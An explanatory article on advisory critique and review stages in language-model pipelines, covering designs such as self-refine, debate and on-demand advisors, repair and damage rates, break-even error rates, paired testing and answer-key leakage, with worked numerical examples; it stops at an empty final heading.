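# Advisory critique and review stages in AI pipelines: do they change the final output, and how to tell

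## What an advisory review stage is

An advisory review stage is a step in an AI system that produces criticism or analysis before the final output. The final output does not have to take this feedback into account. Most systems with such a stage run on large language models. Developers can add the stage with prompts alone, by asking a model for an answer, then for a critique of that answer, then for the answer again. They use this pattern in tools that write code, solve mathematics problems, search the web and draft scientific papers.

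An advisory review stage is hard to judge because the model that writes the final answer can ignore the advice. It may disregard a correct critique, or follow a mistaken one and spoil a good answer. The answer may also improve for reasons that have little to do with the critique, such as the model getting a second attempt. Nobody can tell these cases apart by reading the critique alone.

The *decider* is the model or person that produces the final output. The *draft* is the answer that exists before the review or, if the system has no draft, the answer the decider gives when run without the review stage. The *reviewer* writes the critique and can be the same model as the decider, another model, a model trained for the job, or a person. A review stage is *advisory* if the decider reads the reviewer's output but need not follow it. A *gate* is binding, so work that fails it cannot go forward.

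### Advice, gates and overrides

The same review can serve as advice in one system and as a gate in another. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a service in which several models examine a pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) and post comments on the lines where they find faults. The comments have severity labels but don't approve or block the change, and the accompanying status check always ends as "neutral". A team that wants a gate can have its own automated checks read the number of serious findings from the same review and block the merge if there are any.

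GitHub's Copilot reviewer is also advisory by default. It leaves a "Comment", which does not count toward the approvals a change needs. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators make Copilot's approval count, which makes the review part of a gate.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a full gate in a system that plans and runs simulations of materials. Before one of the system's agents can submit a job, two critic models read the agent's whole working history and vote Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. If the verdict is still "revise" when the critics' retry limit is reached, the system marks the subtask as failed. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, review is advisory. Its model reviewers may point out missing information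 or poor structure, but the manuscript's human owner can overrule them.

A reviewer can also have more power than a gate gives it. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, compares reviewers whose recommendation automatically replaces the original decision with reviewers who may replace it only after documenting a specific violation and a valid remedy. (Ali calls the restricted rule an "evidence gate", but it restrains the reviewer, so it is not a gate in the sense defined above.) Ali's argument also applies to advisory stages. Limiting which decisions a reviewer can change also limits the damage it can do. A decider who may refuse advice can reject bad critiques, but can also reject good ones.

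### One problem, five designs

Suppose a shop takes 25% off an $80 jacket, then a further 20% off the reduced price. The first discount brings the price to $60, and the second brings it to $48, which is what the customer pays. It is easy to add the percentages by mistake, take 45% off, and answer $44.

In the simplest design, the model writes its analysis before giving any answer. For example, it writes that the discounts apply one after the other, so the 20% comes off $60, and then states a price. Because there is no earlier draft to compare with the answer, you have to run the same model without the analysis to see what the analysis contributed. The model may write the correct analysis and still answer $44. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried this design in *Constitutional AI*, where a model reasoned step by step before stating which of two replies was less harmful.

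In *draft, critique, revision*, one model writes, critiques and revises the draft in separate calls. Suppose its draft answers a discount problem with $44. A new prompt gives the model the problem and the draft and asks for feedback, and it writes that the second discount should come off the reduced price. Another prompt gives it everything so far and asks for a better answer. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses this loop. Its prompts ask for feedback that points to specific phrases in the draft and proposes a specific change. Each new round includes the earlier drafts and feedback, and the loop runs until it meets a stopping condition, for up to four rounds in the paper's experiments. Because the same model reviews the draft and decides the final answer, the confusion that led it to $44 may also make it miss the error in its critique.

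A second model can write the critique instead. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), one model solves the problem, and a reviewer sees the problem and the solution but no answer key. The reviewer either accepts the solution as the final answer or rejects it with a written critique, in which case the solver revises it once. This stage looks a little like a gate because a rejection forces another attempt, but it is advisory because the solver can read the objection and return $44 again.

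With an *advisor on demand*, the decider chooses when to ask for advice. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) give an agent (a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as search) an extra tool that calls a critic. In the jacket problem, the agent might reach $60 and call the critic because it is unclear what the 20% refers to. The critic reads the work so far and returns an analysis with advice, and the agent then picks its next step. Anthropic sells a version called *The advisor strategy* (2026), in which a cheaper model consults a stronger one. With either version, the agent may never call, or may call only after it has committed to $44. Polezhaev and colleagues also describe schedules that bring in the critic at a random step, whether or not the agent has asked for help. These schedules don't depend on the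 agent to call, but the advice can arrive too early, too late, or when nothing is wrong.

The last design is *debate before a judge*. One model defends $48, another defends $44, and each answers the other's arguments. A judge, who may be a model or a person, reads the exchange and states a price. The judge is the decider, and the debaters are the reviewers, although neither needs to be neutral. The draft is the price the judge would have given without reading the debate. Ali notes that debate was originally proposed for scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not easily check alone. Some later systems drop the judge and let the models vote, so the exchange is no longer advisory because the group makes the decision.

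### What can happen to a draft

In any design, both the draft and the final answer can be right or wrong. For problems with a checkable answer, there are five possible outcomes.

| Draft | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $48 (right) | $48 | Kept |
| $48 (right) | $44 | Damage |
| $44 (wrong) | $48 | Repair |
| $44 (wrong) | $44 | Error left in place |
| $44 (wrong) | $40 | Miscorrection |

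In a miscorrection, the decider acts on a sound critique but still gets the answer wrong. For example, the reviewer correctly objects that the second discount should come off the reduced price. The decider starts again from $60 but subtracts $20 instead of 20%, and arrives at $40 instead of $48. A count of right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish this case from one where the original error was left unchanged.

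The *repair rate*, *r*, is the share of wrong drafts that become right. The *damage rate*, *d*, is the share of right drafts that become wrong. The two rates are shares of different groups of drafts, so subtracting one from the other does not give the stage's net effect. If most drafts are right, the stage can damage more answers than it repairs even when *d* is much smaller than *r*.

Damage usually starts with a *false rejection*, in which the reviewer rejects a correct draft, but a false rejection causes none if the decider keeps the draft's answer. For example, a reviewer may insist that the percentages add up to 45, and the decider may still keep the correct answer of $48. Tanveer therefore splits the rejections that change nothing into two groups: those where the draft was wrong, so an error survived, and those where it was right, so the false rejection did no harm.

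### Rubber-stamping and neglect

Now suppose the draft and the final answer are both $44. The review stage ran and cost money, but the error is still there. Two different faults can produce this result.

In one case, the reviewer wrote that the calculation looked correct. If a reviewer habitually approves drafts, and approves wrong ones about as often as right ones, it is *rubber-stamping*. Its approval carries no information about whether a draft is right, however fluent its comments are.

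In the other, the reviewer wrote that the 20% should come off $60, but the decider still returned $44. This is *neglect*, where the reviewer is right and the decider does not act on the critique. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "reviewer–solver decoupling" and stresses that the model solving the problem need not follow the critique routed to it.

Rubber-stamping and neglect need largely different fixes. To fix rubber-stamping, a developer needs a better reviewer, or one with more information or tools, such as the ability to run the code it is reviewing. A better reviewer doesn't fix neglect, because the existing one had already found the error. The developer instead has to change how the critique reaches the decider or what the decider does with it. Drafts and final answers aren't enough to tell which problem occurred; the developer also needs the text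 of the review and an independent way of knowing whether the draft was right.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, though people often cite it as evidence. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are correct, and two reviewers each approve 90. The first approves all the correct drafts and rejects all the wrong ones. The second picks its 90 at random, so on average it approves 81 correct drafts and 9 wrong ones. To tell the two apart, someone has to check which drafts are correct and compute separate approval rates for the correct and wrong ones. The first reviewer's rates are 100% and 0%, while the second's are both 90% on average.

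A high approval rate is not evidence that the decider neglects its reviewer either, since the reviewer raises no objection to a draft it approves. The share of drafts that come through the stage unchanged is also misleading, because a decider that leaves 95 of 100 drafts alone may be ignoring its reviewer or may have had 95 drafts that needed no change. Only cases in which the reviewer objected, and was right to, can show neglect. When the decider is strong and the problems are easy, a test of ordinary size can contain hardly any such cases.

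### Where the practice came from

Two papers brought critique followed by revision into wide use. In December 2022 Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, used it to produce training data. They gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, asked it to criticise its own reply using a written principle, and then asked it to rewrite the reply. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times per prompt, picking one of 16 principles at random each time, and trained a model on the rewritten replies. Users of the finished model never saw the critiques. The paper also compares this method with one that asks for the revision directly, an early test of whether the critique makes a difference. In March 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, which uses critique and revision when the model is answering a request. It needs no training, so anyone with access to a capable model could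 add a critique step to an existing product.

### Why people add the stage

Developers usually add a review stage to improve accuracy. Madaan and colleagues compare models to human writers, who seldom keep a first draft unchanged, and argue that a model that misses a requirement on its first attempt may still be able to give useful feedback on what it wrote. A second model may catch more, because it doesn't necessarily have the same blind spots. Both arguments concern what a reviewer could notice, but the decider may still ignore the feedback, and the reviewer may also criticize correct work.

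Others want a record that people can inspect. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step in their main experiments partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent, and *Paper Pilot* provides for a log of each drafting round with the reviewer's comments and any unresolved risks. Such a log shows what the reviewer wrote, but not whether the comments influenced the output. A reader who finds a sensible critique next to a sensible answer can easily assume that the critique shaped the answer when it did not. Customers also can't always read the record. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the advice from some advisor models comes back encrypted.

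An advisory stage can also save money. A strong model costs more for each word it reads or writes, so a developer can have a cheaper model do most of a long task and pay for the strong one only at a few difficult points. The adviser can also be the smaller model. Polezhaev and colleagues train a small critic by rewarding it whenever the agent it advises succeeds, then pair it with agents built on much larger models. In both cases, the saving depends on the advice being short and the decider using it, because the developer pays for the advice even if the decider ignores it.

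## Testing whether the stage improves final outputs

A developer can measure what a review stage contributes by running the same tasks with and without it and scoring both sets of outputs by the same rule. If the system writes a draft before the review, the draft is the output without the stage, so one run supplies both scores. If the reviewer interrupts an agent partway through a task, there is no finished draft, so the developer has to run each task twice.

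The developer then has to compare the outputs task by task, because two accuracy totals give only the net change. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had two small models each solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after reading the other model's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. The totals alone would show this 16-point drop, but not that Llama had corrected over a third of its errors. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers, changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The models read worked solutions rather than critiques, but the same counting applies to a critique stage.

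### The two-by-two table

Each task falls into one of four cells.

| | Right with the stage | Wrong with the stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | Kept | Damage |
| **Wrong without it** | Repair | Still wrong |

The "still wrong" cell includes both errors left in place and miscorrections.

Let *p* be the share of tasks that are wrong without the stage. The stage repairs a share *r* of these, which adds *p*·*r* to accuracy. The remaining tasks, a share 1 − *p*, are right without the stage. It damages a share *d* of them, which takes away (1 − *p*)·*d*. So:

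change in accuracy = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

The stage breaks even when the two terms are equal. Solving *p*·*r* = (1 − *p*)·*d* for *p* gives the break-even error rate:

*p\** = *d* / (*r* + *d*)

The stage raises accuracy if the share of wrong answers is above *p\** and lowers it if the share is below. The formula is exact for the tasks the developer measured, but its rates may not hold for new tasks.

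Both columns must record whether the final output is correct. Reitich points out that a table comparing an answer's correctness with a judge's verdict instead measures how often the judge is wrong.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer tests a stage on 200 tasks. Without the stage, 60 answers are wrong. The stage corrects 15 of those and makes 7 of the 140 right answers wrong. Then *p* is 60/200 or 30%, *r* is 15/60 or 25%, and *d* is 7/140 or 5%. Accuracy rises by 0.30 × 0.25 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, from 70% to 74%. The break-even error rate is 0.05/(0.25 + 0.05), or 16.7%, well below the model's 30%.

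This apparent improvement could be luck. The usual check is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes its use for comparing two models on the same items. The test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed, here 15 + 7 = 22. If the stage had no net effect, each change would be equally likely to be a repair or a damage, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7, in either direction, would occur about 13% of the time. This is the test's p-value (unrelated to the error rate *p*), and researchers conventionally want it below 5%.

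So the 4-point gain doesn't yet show whether the stage helps. With 22 changed tasks, the split would have to be at least 17 to 5 to pass the test. The other 178 tasks don't affect the test, so a trial that sounds large can still be inconclusive. If the developer ran 400 tasks and saw the same rates, the split would be 30 to 14 and the p-value about 0.02.

### When the base model improves

Now suppose the developer switches to a better model that gets only 10 of the 200 tasks wrong, and *r* and *d* stay the same. The error rate is 5%, far below the break-even rate of 16.7%. The stage now lowers accuracy by 3.5 percentage points (0.05 × 0.25 − 0.95 × 0.05 = −0.035), because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to damage. A stage that improved accuracy with one model can therefore reduce it after an upgrade, even if the stage itself hasn't changed.

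The break-even ratio of repair rate to damage rate rises with accuracy. Reitich calculates that the repair rate must be 3 times the damage rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. At 95% accuracy, even a stage that repairs every error causes a net loss if its damage rate exceeds 1/19, or about 5.3%. *HalluPrism* (2026) concludes from the same arithmetic that once a model is right more than half the time, cutting the damage rate by one point helps more than raising the repair rate by one point.

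The break-even error rate can vary a lot between designs. *AMTFV* (2026) reports that its method, which verifies mathematical answers with tools, repaired 18.4% of wrong answers and damaged 2.8% of right ones, which gives a break-even error rate of 13%. The paper's figures for two rival methods, ProgCo and ProgCo-Py, give 28% and 26%. If those rates held for a model that gets 20% of its answers wrong, AMTFV would raise the model's accuracy and both rivals would lower it.

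These rates may change with the model, though. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that DeepSeek, the strongest of three models, was the worst at fixing its own mistakes. It corrected about 20% of its errors in the first round of reflection and then stalled, while GPT-3.5 reached 68% by the third round. The paper's proposed explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to fix. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's. If this pattern is general, *r* falls as models improve, which makes the stage even less worthwhile. But *d* could fall too if a better model is better at rejecting bad advice, so the developer has to measure both rates again after each change of model.

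The break-even point still applies when the review is repeated. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges to *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is 1 − *p\**. In the worked case that is 83.3%. The weaker model rises towards it from 70%, reaching 74% after one round and 76.8% after two, while the stronger one falls towards it from 95%. DeepSeek's stall after one round suggests that real repair rates aren't constant, so 83.3% is best treated as a rough guide.

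### Changes that would have happened anyway

Most models generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same task can produce different outputs even without a review stage. Some of the fixes and new errors that appear to come from review are just this random variation.

Variation between runs can account for much of an apparent improvement. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that takes over a simulated robot arm when it seems stuck and then hands control back. On a task with a hammer, 63.5% of the failed runs succeeded when rerun with the correction, but 43.2% of the same failed runs also succeeded when rerun without it. About two-thirds of the apparent repair rate was therefore variation in the robot's own behaviour. Rerunning the task without the correction also turned 36.8% of successes into failures, compared with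 29.1% with the correction.

This kind of variation inflates *r* and *d*, so interpreting them separately requires measuring them for a plain re-run as well. It does not inflate the net change, because a plain re-run on average gains as many successes as it loses. The hammer task still showed a net gain of 13.5 points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7), while the other three tasks showed no detectable gain.

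In the same experiment, a larger sample changed the verdict on one task, which looked clearly unsuitable for correction after 324 pairs of runs but was almost exactly at break-even after 972. When the researchers repeated the same 324 pairs eleven times with identical code, the success rate without correction varied by 14.5 points between rounds. Comparing this week's results with last month's baseline is therefore risky, and running both versions at the same time is safer.

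McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Repeated runs of one task are not independent, nor are questions about the same document. Treating them as separate evidence makes a result look more certain than it is, so Sheng and colleagues resampled whole tasks, with all their repeats, to calculate their intervals. Testing several versions of a stage also raises the chance of a false positive. If a developer tests ten useless reviewer prompts independently at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a method that handles both problems and tests it on six models that answered the same 1,497 questions.

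### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) applied the paired design to a critic that monitors running agents. They trained the critic, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from earlier agent runs, each labelled by whether its run succeeded. After each action in a new run, the critic estimates the chance that the run will fail and intervenes if that chance exceeds 60%, at most three times per task.

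The critic was excellent by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a random step from a failed run a higher risk score than a random step from a successful run. A critic that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The researchers computed the AUROC on 1,372 steps, which came from only 21 tasks that the critic had not seen in training.

The experiments compared two ways of intervening. In the advisory version, the agent receives a warning but its action stands. In the other, which goes further than advice, the system undoes the action and the agent tries again. Each version used either raw risk scores or scores adjusted to correct the critic's overconfidence, giving four variants. The tests covered three agents and three benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks; and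 ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over two or three runs, with the change in points in brackets.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 (−2.3) | 49.7 (−7.3) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 (0.0) | 66.7 (−3.6) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 (−25.5) | 34.7 (−29.3) |
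| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 (−4.4) | 8.9 (−10.0) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 (−3.3) | 23.3 (−11.1) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 (−30.0) | 12.2 (−34.5) |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 (+2.8) | 6.9 (+1.1) |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 (+1.1) | 13.4 (−1.3) |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 (+0.5) | 15.3 (−0.8) |

No variant improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The paper's headline losses for MiniMax-M2.1, 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA, come from the least harmful variant on each benchmark. With the worst variants, it lost 29 and 34.5 points. The 30 GAIA tasks are enough to detect only effects of about 12 points or more, so the other two agents' losses there may be due to chance, but MiniMax-M2.1's loss is far too large to be explained that way.

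An accurate critic can do this much harm because AUROC measures only how well it detects errors, not how the agent responds to its flags. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) accounts for both by writing each rate as a product. The repair rate is the share of errors that the critic flags, multiplied by the share of flagged errors that the agent then fixes. The damage rate is the share of correct answers that the critic flags, multiplied by the share of those that the agent then makes wrong.

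Vasudev and colleagues found that on HotPotQA every loss came from the critic interrupting an agent that would otherwise have given the right answer within its first two steps. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent identified Laurie Metcalf at once, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered further interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Across HotPotQA, the share of tasks on which MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

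The researchers also interrupted Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA at random, as often as the critic would have. Its success rate was 49%, compared with 51% with the critic and 57% without interruptions. Most of the harm in that setting seems to come from the interruptions themselves. Adjusting the critic's threshold gave a success rate of 54% at best, still below the rate without interruptions.

### Predicting the result from a pilot

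Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying such a critic. Their pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, which failed about 89% of them. They estimated *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%, which gives a break-even failure rate of about 82%. Because the model's failure rate was higher than that, they predicted a gain, and the full test on 202 tasks showed a gain of 2.8 points.

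The pilot correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but it is weaker support than it appears. An agent that succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks succeeds on about five, so the 56% damage rate is based on very few tasks. In the full test, the agent's success rate without the critic was only 5.8%. At that success rate, the pilot's rates imply a gain of about 8 points, but the actual gain was 2.8. The p-value for that gain is 0.014, from a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and the researchers don't appear to have corrected it for trying four variants. They call the result directional evidence.

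The paper also attributes the ALFWorld gains to *d*/*r* being below 1, but its own rates give a ratio of about 4.7 (56% divided by 12%). The ratio of the counts was below 1. The critic damaged fewer runs than it repaired because almost nine in ten runs were failures, which it could only leave alone or improve. This confusion matters because the paper advises against intervening whenever *d*/*r* is above 1. Applied to the rates, that advice would have ruled out the critic on the one benchmark where it helped. The paper's main rule, comparing *p* with *p\**, is safer.

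In another inconsistency, the combined HotPotQA and GAIA counts in its appendix imply net gains for both agents, but the main results show no gain for either. The appendix lists 58 repairs and 13 damages for GLM-4.7, and 66 repairs and 31 damages for Qwen-3-8B. The success rates in the table above are therefore a better guide than the appendix's repair and damage rates.

It is unclear how far the finding extends to written critiques. With the standard warning, the agent learned only that its action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider. A reviewer who explains what is wrong might do better. In a small test, the researchers replaced the warning with a short message written by the agent's own model. Qwen-3-8B rose from 49.7% to 54%, still below its 57% without a critic, while MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

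### Leakage of the answer key

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated how much a perfect critic could improve results on HotPotQA by undoing actions only in runs that would otherwise fail. The gains were 7.7, 4.7 and 4.0 points for the three agents. Such a critic never intervenes in a run that would succeed, so *d* is zero and the gain is *p*·*r*. They present these gains as a ceiling because nobody can know in advance which runs will fail.

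The same advantage can be hidden in an experiment. Suppose a program checks each draft against the answer key and calls the reviewer only if the draft is wrong. This is *leakage* of the answer key, and it means the stage can never make a correct draft wrong. In the worked case, the measured gain would be 7.5 points instead of 4. With the better model, a true loss of 3.5 points would become an apparent gain of 1.25. Even a worthless critique looks useful under this setup if a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. There is no answer key in real use, so the gain from leakage disappears.

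*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that early work on self-correction had this flaw, because it used the answer key to decide when to revise. Reitich later used the paper's GPT-4 totals on 200 school mathematics problems to work out how many wrong answers were corrected and how many right answers were made wrong. When the key was used, the number of right answers rose from 191 to 195, so four answers must have been corrected and none made wrong. Without the key, the number fell from 191 to 183. That could mean none were corrected and 8 were made wrong, 9 were corrected and 17 were made wrong, or anything in between. Finding out which would require the results for each problem.

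Leakage can also come from the choice of settings. If a developer tries one, two and three rounds of review on the test questions and reports the best result, they have used the test answers to choose the number of rounds. They can avoid this by choosing settings on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. A reviewer can use a check that will also be available in real use, such as running the tests that come with a piece of software, without causing leakage.

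### Spending the same budget another way

A review stage uses extra computation, which often improves answers even without review. Three rounds of critique and revision take seven model calls, one for the draft and two for each round. A fair test compares the result with a matched-compute baseline, in which the same model uses a similar amount of computation without any review.

The most common version is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and the system returns the most frequent answer. This requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. For code or essays, the alternative is *best of N*, in which the model writes N complete outputs and a selector, often a verifier, picks one. If the selector uses the answer key, the baseline has the same leak as before. Vasudev and colleagues' best-of-two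 ceiling, 6.7 to 11 points above a single run, depends on such a perfect selector.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods, several of them built around self-review, with voting at the same number of generated tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each answered 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Mirzaei drew 16 answers per question to find how accurate voting is at different token counts.

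No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. On the easier benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.7% with the Self-Refine loop of critique and revision, using 1,374 tokens per question. Voting with the same number of tokens scored 92.3%. On the harder benchmark, Self-Refine scored 66.7% and voting scored 73.0%. A single answer with no review also scored 88.7% and 66.7%, so the loop used about five times the tokens for no net gain. Comparing the loop only with the single answer would not have revealed that the same tokens could have raised scores by 4 to 6 points.

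The study has only one author and tests only small models on mathematics tasks, which limits its findings. With 150 questions, it can usually detect only differences of at least five or six points, so the 26 unclear comparisons may include small gains or losses.

Whether two budgets are equal also depends on which tokens are counted. Mirzaei counted only the tokens that the model wrote, but a reviewer also has to read the draft. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), one verification by a step-by-step proof checker uses as much of the budget as 8 attempts at the problem when only written tokens are counted, and as much as 19 when read tokens are included. A developer should choose the measure that matches the actual bill, or report both.

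Majority voting can be a weak baseline. If a model's most common answer to a hard question is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), which studies small models, cites earlier work in which extra samples helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. If the reviser reads several drafts at once, *Learning to Refine* (2025) offers a closer comparison, which is a majority vote over those same drafts.

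Some refinement methods have beaten voting with equal compute. *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to guide refinement, reports scoring 11.7 points higher than a 20-answer vote on one hard mathematics contest, with nearly the same number of tokens. On two other contests, it roughly tied with the vote while using less than a quarter of the tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that sequential refinement beat parallel voting for models from three families. Both papers introduce the winning methods themselves, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. But they used newer models than Mirzaei did, and a developer with a capable model can't assume that voting will do better.

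## Following a critique from detection to repair

Comparing a system with and without its review stage shows whether the stage helps, but not why it fails. For a critique to repair a wrong draft, the reviewer has to object to the draft, the decider has to change the answer, and the new answer has to be right. A developer who logs the draft, the review and the final answer for every task can count how many wrong drafts fail at each step.

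### A worked log

Suppose a developer runs 40 tasks that have an answer key. The drafts are right on 24 and wrong on 16.

| Tasks | Draft | Reviewer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Right | Approves | Unchanged | Kept |
| 2 | Right | Objects | Unchanged | Kept despite a false rejection |
| 1 | Right | Objects | Changed, wrong | Damage |
| 4 | Wrong | Approves | Unchanged | Missed by the reviewer |
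| 6 | Wrong | Objects | Unchanged | Neglect |
| 2 | Wrong | Objects | Changed, wrong | Miscorrection |
| 4 | Wrong | Objects | Changed, right | Repair |

The developer can calculate these rates from the log:

| Measure | Definition | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of objections that concern a wrong draft | 12 of 15, 80% |
| Recall | Share of wrong drafts that draw an objection | 12 of 16, 75% |
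| Uptake | Share of correct critiques after which the answer changes | 6 of 12, 50% |
| Neglect | Share of correct critiques after which it does not | 6 of 12, 50% |
| Success after a change | Share of those changed answers that are right | 4 of 6, 67% |
| Repair after a correct critique | Uptake multiplied by success | 4 of 12, 33% |

The repair rate *r* from the previous section is the product of recall, uptake and success after a change: 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.67 = 0.25, or 4 of the 16 wrong drafts. If the other two rates stayed the same, the stage would repair about 5 drafts with perfect recall, 6 if every changed answer were right, and 8 with full uptake. This developer should therefore start with how the decider handles critiques. This is only a rough guide, because a decider that follows every correct critique will probably follow more of the mistaken ones too.

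Precision is not a factor in the product, but it affects the damage rate through false rejections. A reviewer can therefore have very high precision in a stage that repairs almost nothing.

These counts treat an objection as correct whenever the draft is wrong, even if the reviewer gives a bad reason. If a reviewer rejects the $44 answer to the jacket problem because it leaves out sales tax, the log records a correct critique, and a decider that sensibly ignores it is counted as neglecting a correct critique. To distinguish sound objections from ones like this, someone has to read a sample of the critiques and check whether they identify the real error.

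The product also assumes that every repair follows an objection. A model can sometimes fix an undetected error by solving the problem again. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them. Giving Claude its own guess about the error's location lowered the correction rate to 12.8%. Repairs that follow an approval need their own row in the log, or the reviewer will get credit for them.

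### Precise reviews that rarely changed the answer

Yang and colleagues measured these steps on 4,181 competition problems from Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark with ten levels of difficulty. One open model, gpt-oss-120b, played every role, including an evaluator that marked submitted answers against the answer key. They compared four protocols:

- *One-shot.* The model answers once.
- *Single agent.* The model has up to three submissions. After a wrong one, the evaluator reports the failure and gives a hint that does not reveal the answer.
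- *Pipeline.* A planner outlines an approach, a solver writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. The pipeline allows two of these rounds before each submission and, like the single agent, up to three submissions.
- *Broadcast.* Three copies of the model discuss a shared answer, and any of them can propose a correction to it. All three must approve the answer before it goes to the evaluator. This protocol also allows up to three submissions.

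| Protocol | Right at first submission | Right after up to three | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| Single agent | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Broadcast | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

Leakage of the answer key inflates the results after three submissions, so the first-submission results are a better guide to real use. On the first submission, both collaborative protocols did much better than the single agent, with most of the gain on harder problems. On the two easiest levels, they added at most about two points.

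The pipeline's reviewer was much more precise than broadcast's, but its critiques changed the answer far less often.

| | Pipeline | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Recall | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Uptake | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Success after a change | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Repair after a correct critique | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right drafts still right after a false rejection | 92.1% | 70.8% |
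| Repair rate, all wrong drafts | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Damage rate, all right drafts | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Net gain from review before submission | 5.8 points | 6.7 points |

Sampling error can't explain the uptake gap, which is based on more than 5,200 correct critiques for each protocol and has a 95% interval of 58 to 61 points. The gap is nearly the same under a stricter check that ignores changes in how an answer is written.

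Low uptake only partly explains why the pipeline repaired so little. When its solver changed a wrong answer after a correct critique, the new answer was right 15.1% of the time, half as often as in broadcast. At that rate, even with broadcast's uptake of 93.5%, the pipeline would have repaired 14% of the drafts its reviewer rightly rejected, half of broadcast's 28.6%.

Low uptake also protected the pipeline's correct drafts from mistaken objections. The published rates and counts imply about 850 false rejections in the pipeline and 2,900 in broadcast, and broadcast kept its correct answers less often after a false rejection. As a result, the two review loops had almost the same net gain. Under the formula from the previous section, their repair and damage rates imply that about 64% of the pipeline's drafts were wrong before review, compared with about 41% of broadcast's. Much of broadcast's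 lead therefore seems to have existed before review, possibly because broadcast polls all three models and can adopt the answer of a confident one, which gives it several attempts at a first draft.

The paper's neglect figures, 48.8% for the pipeline and 26.2% for broadcast, count every wrong draft that stayed unchanged, including those the reviewer approved. In the invented log above, the same formula would give 10 of 16, or 62.5%, although only six of those drafts had drawn an objection. Uptake better measures whether the solver ignored its reviewer.

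### What else differed between the protocols

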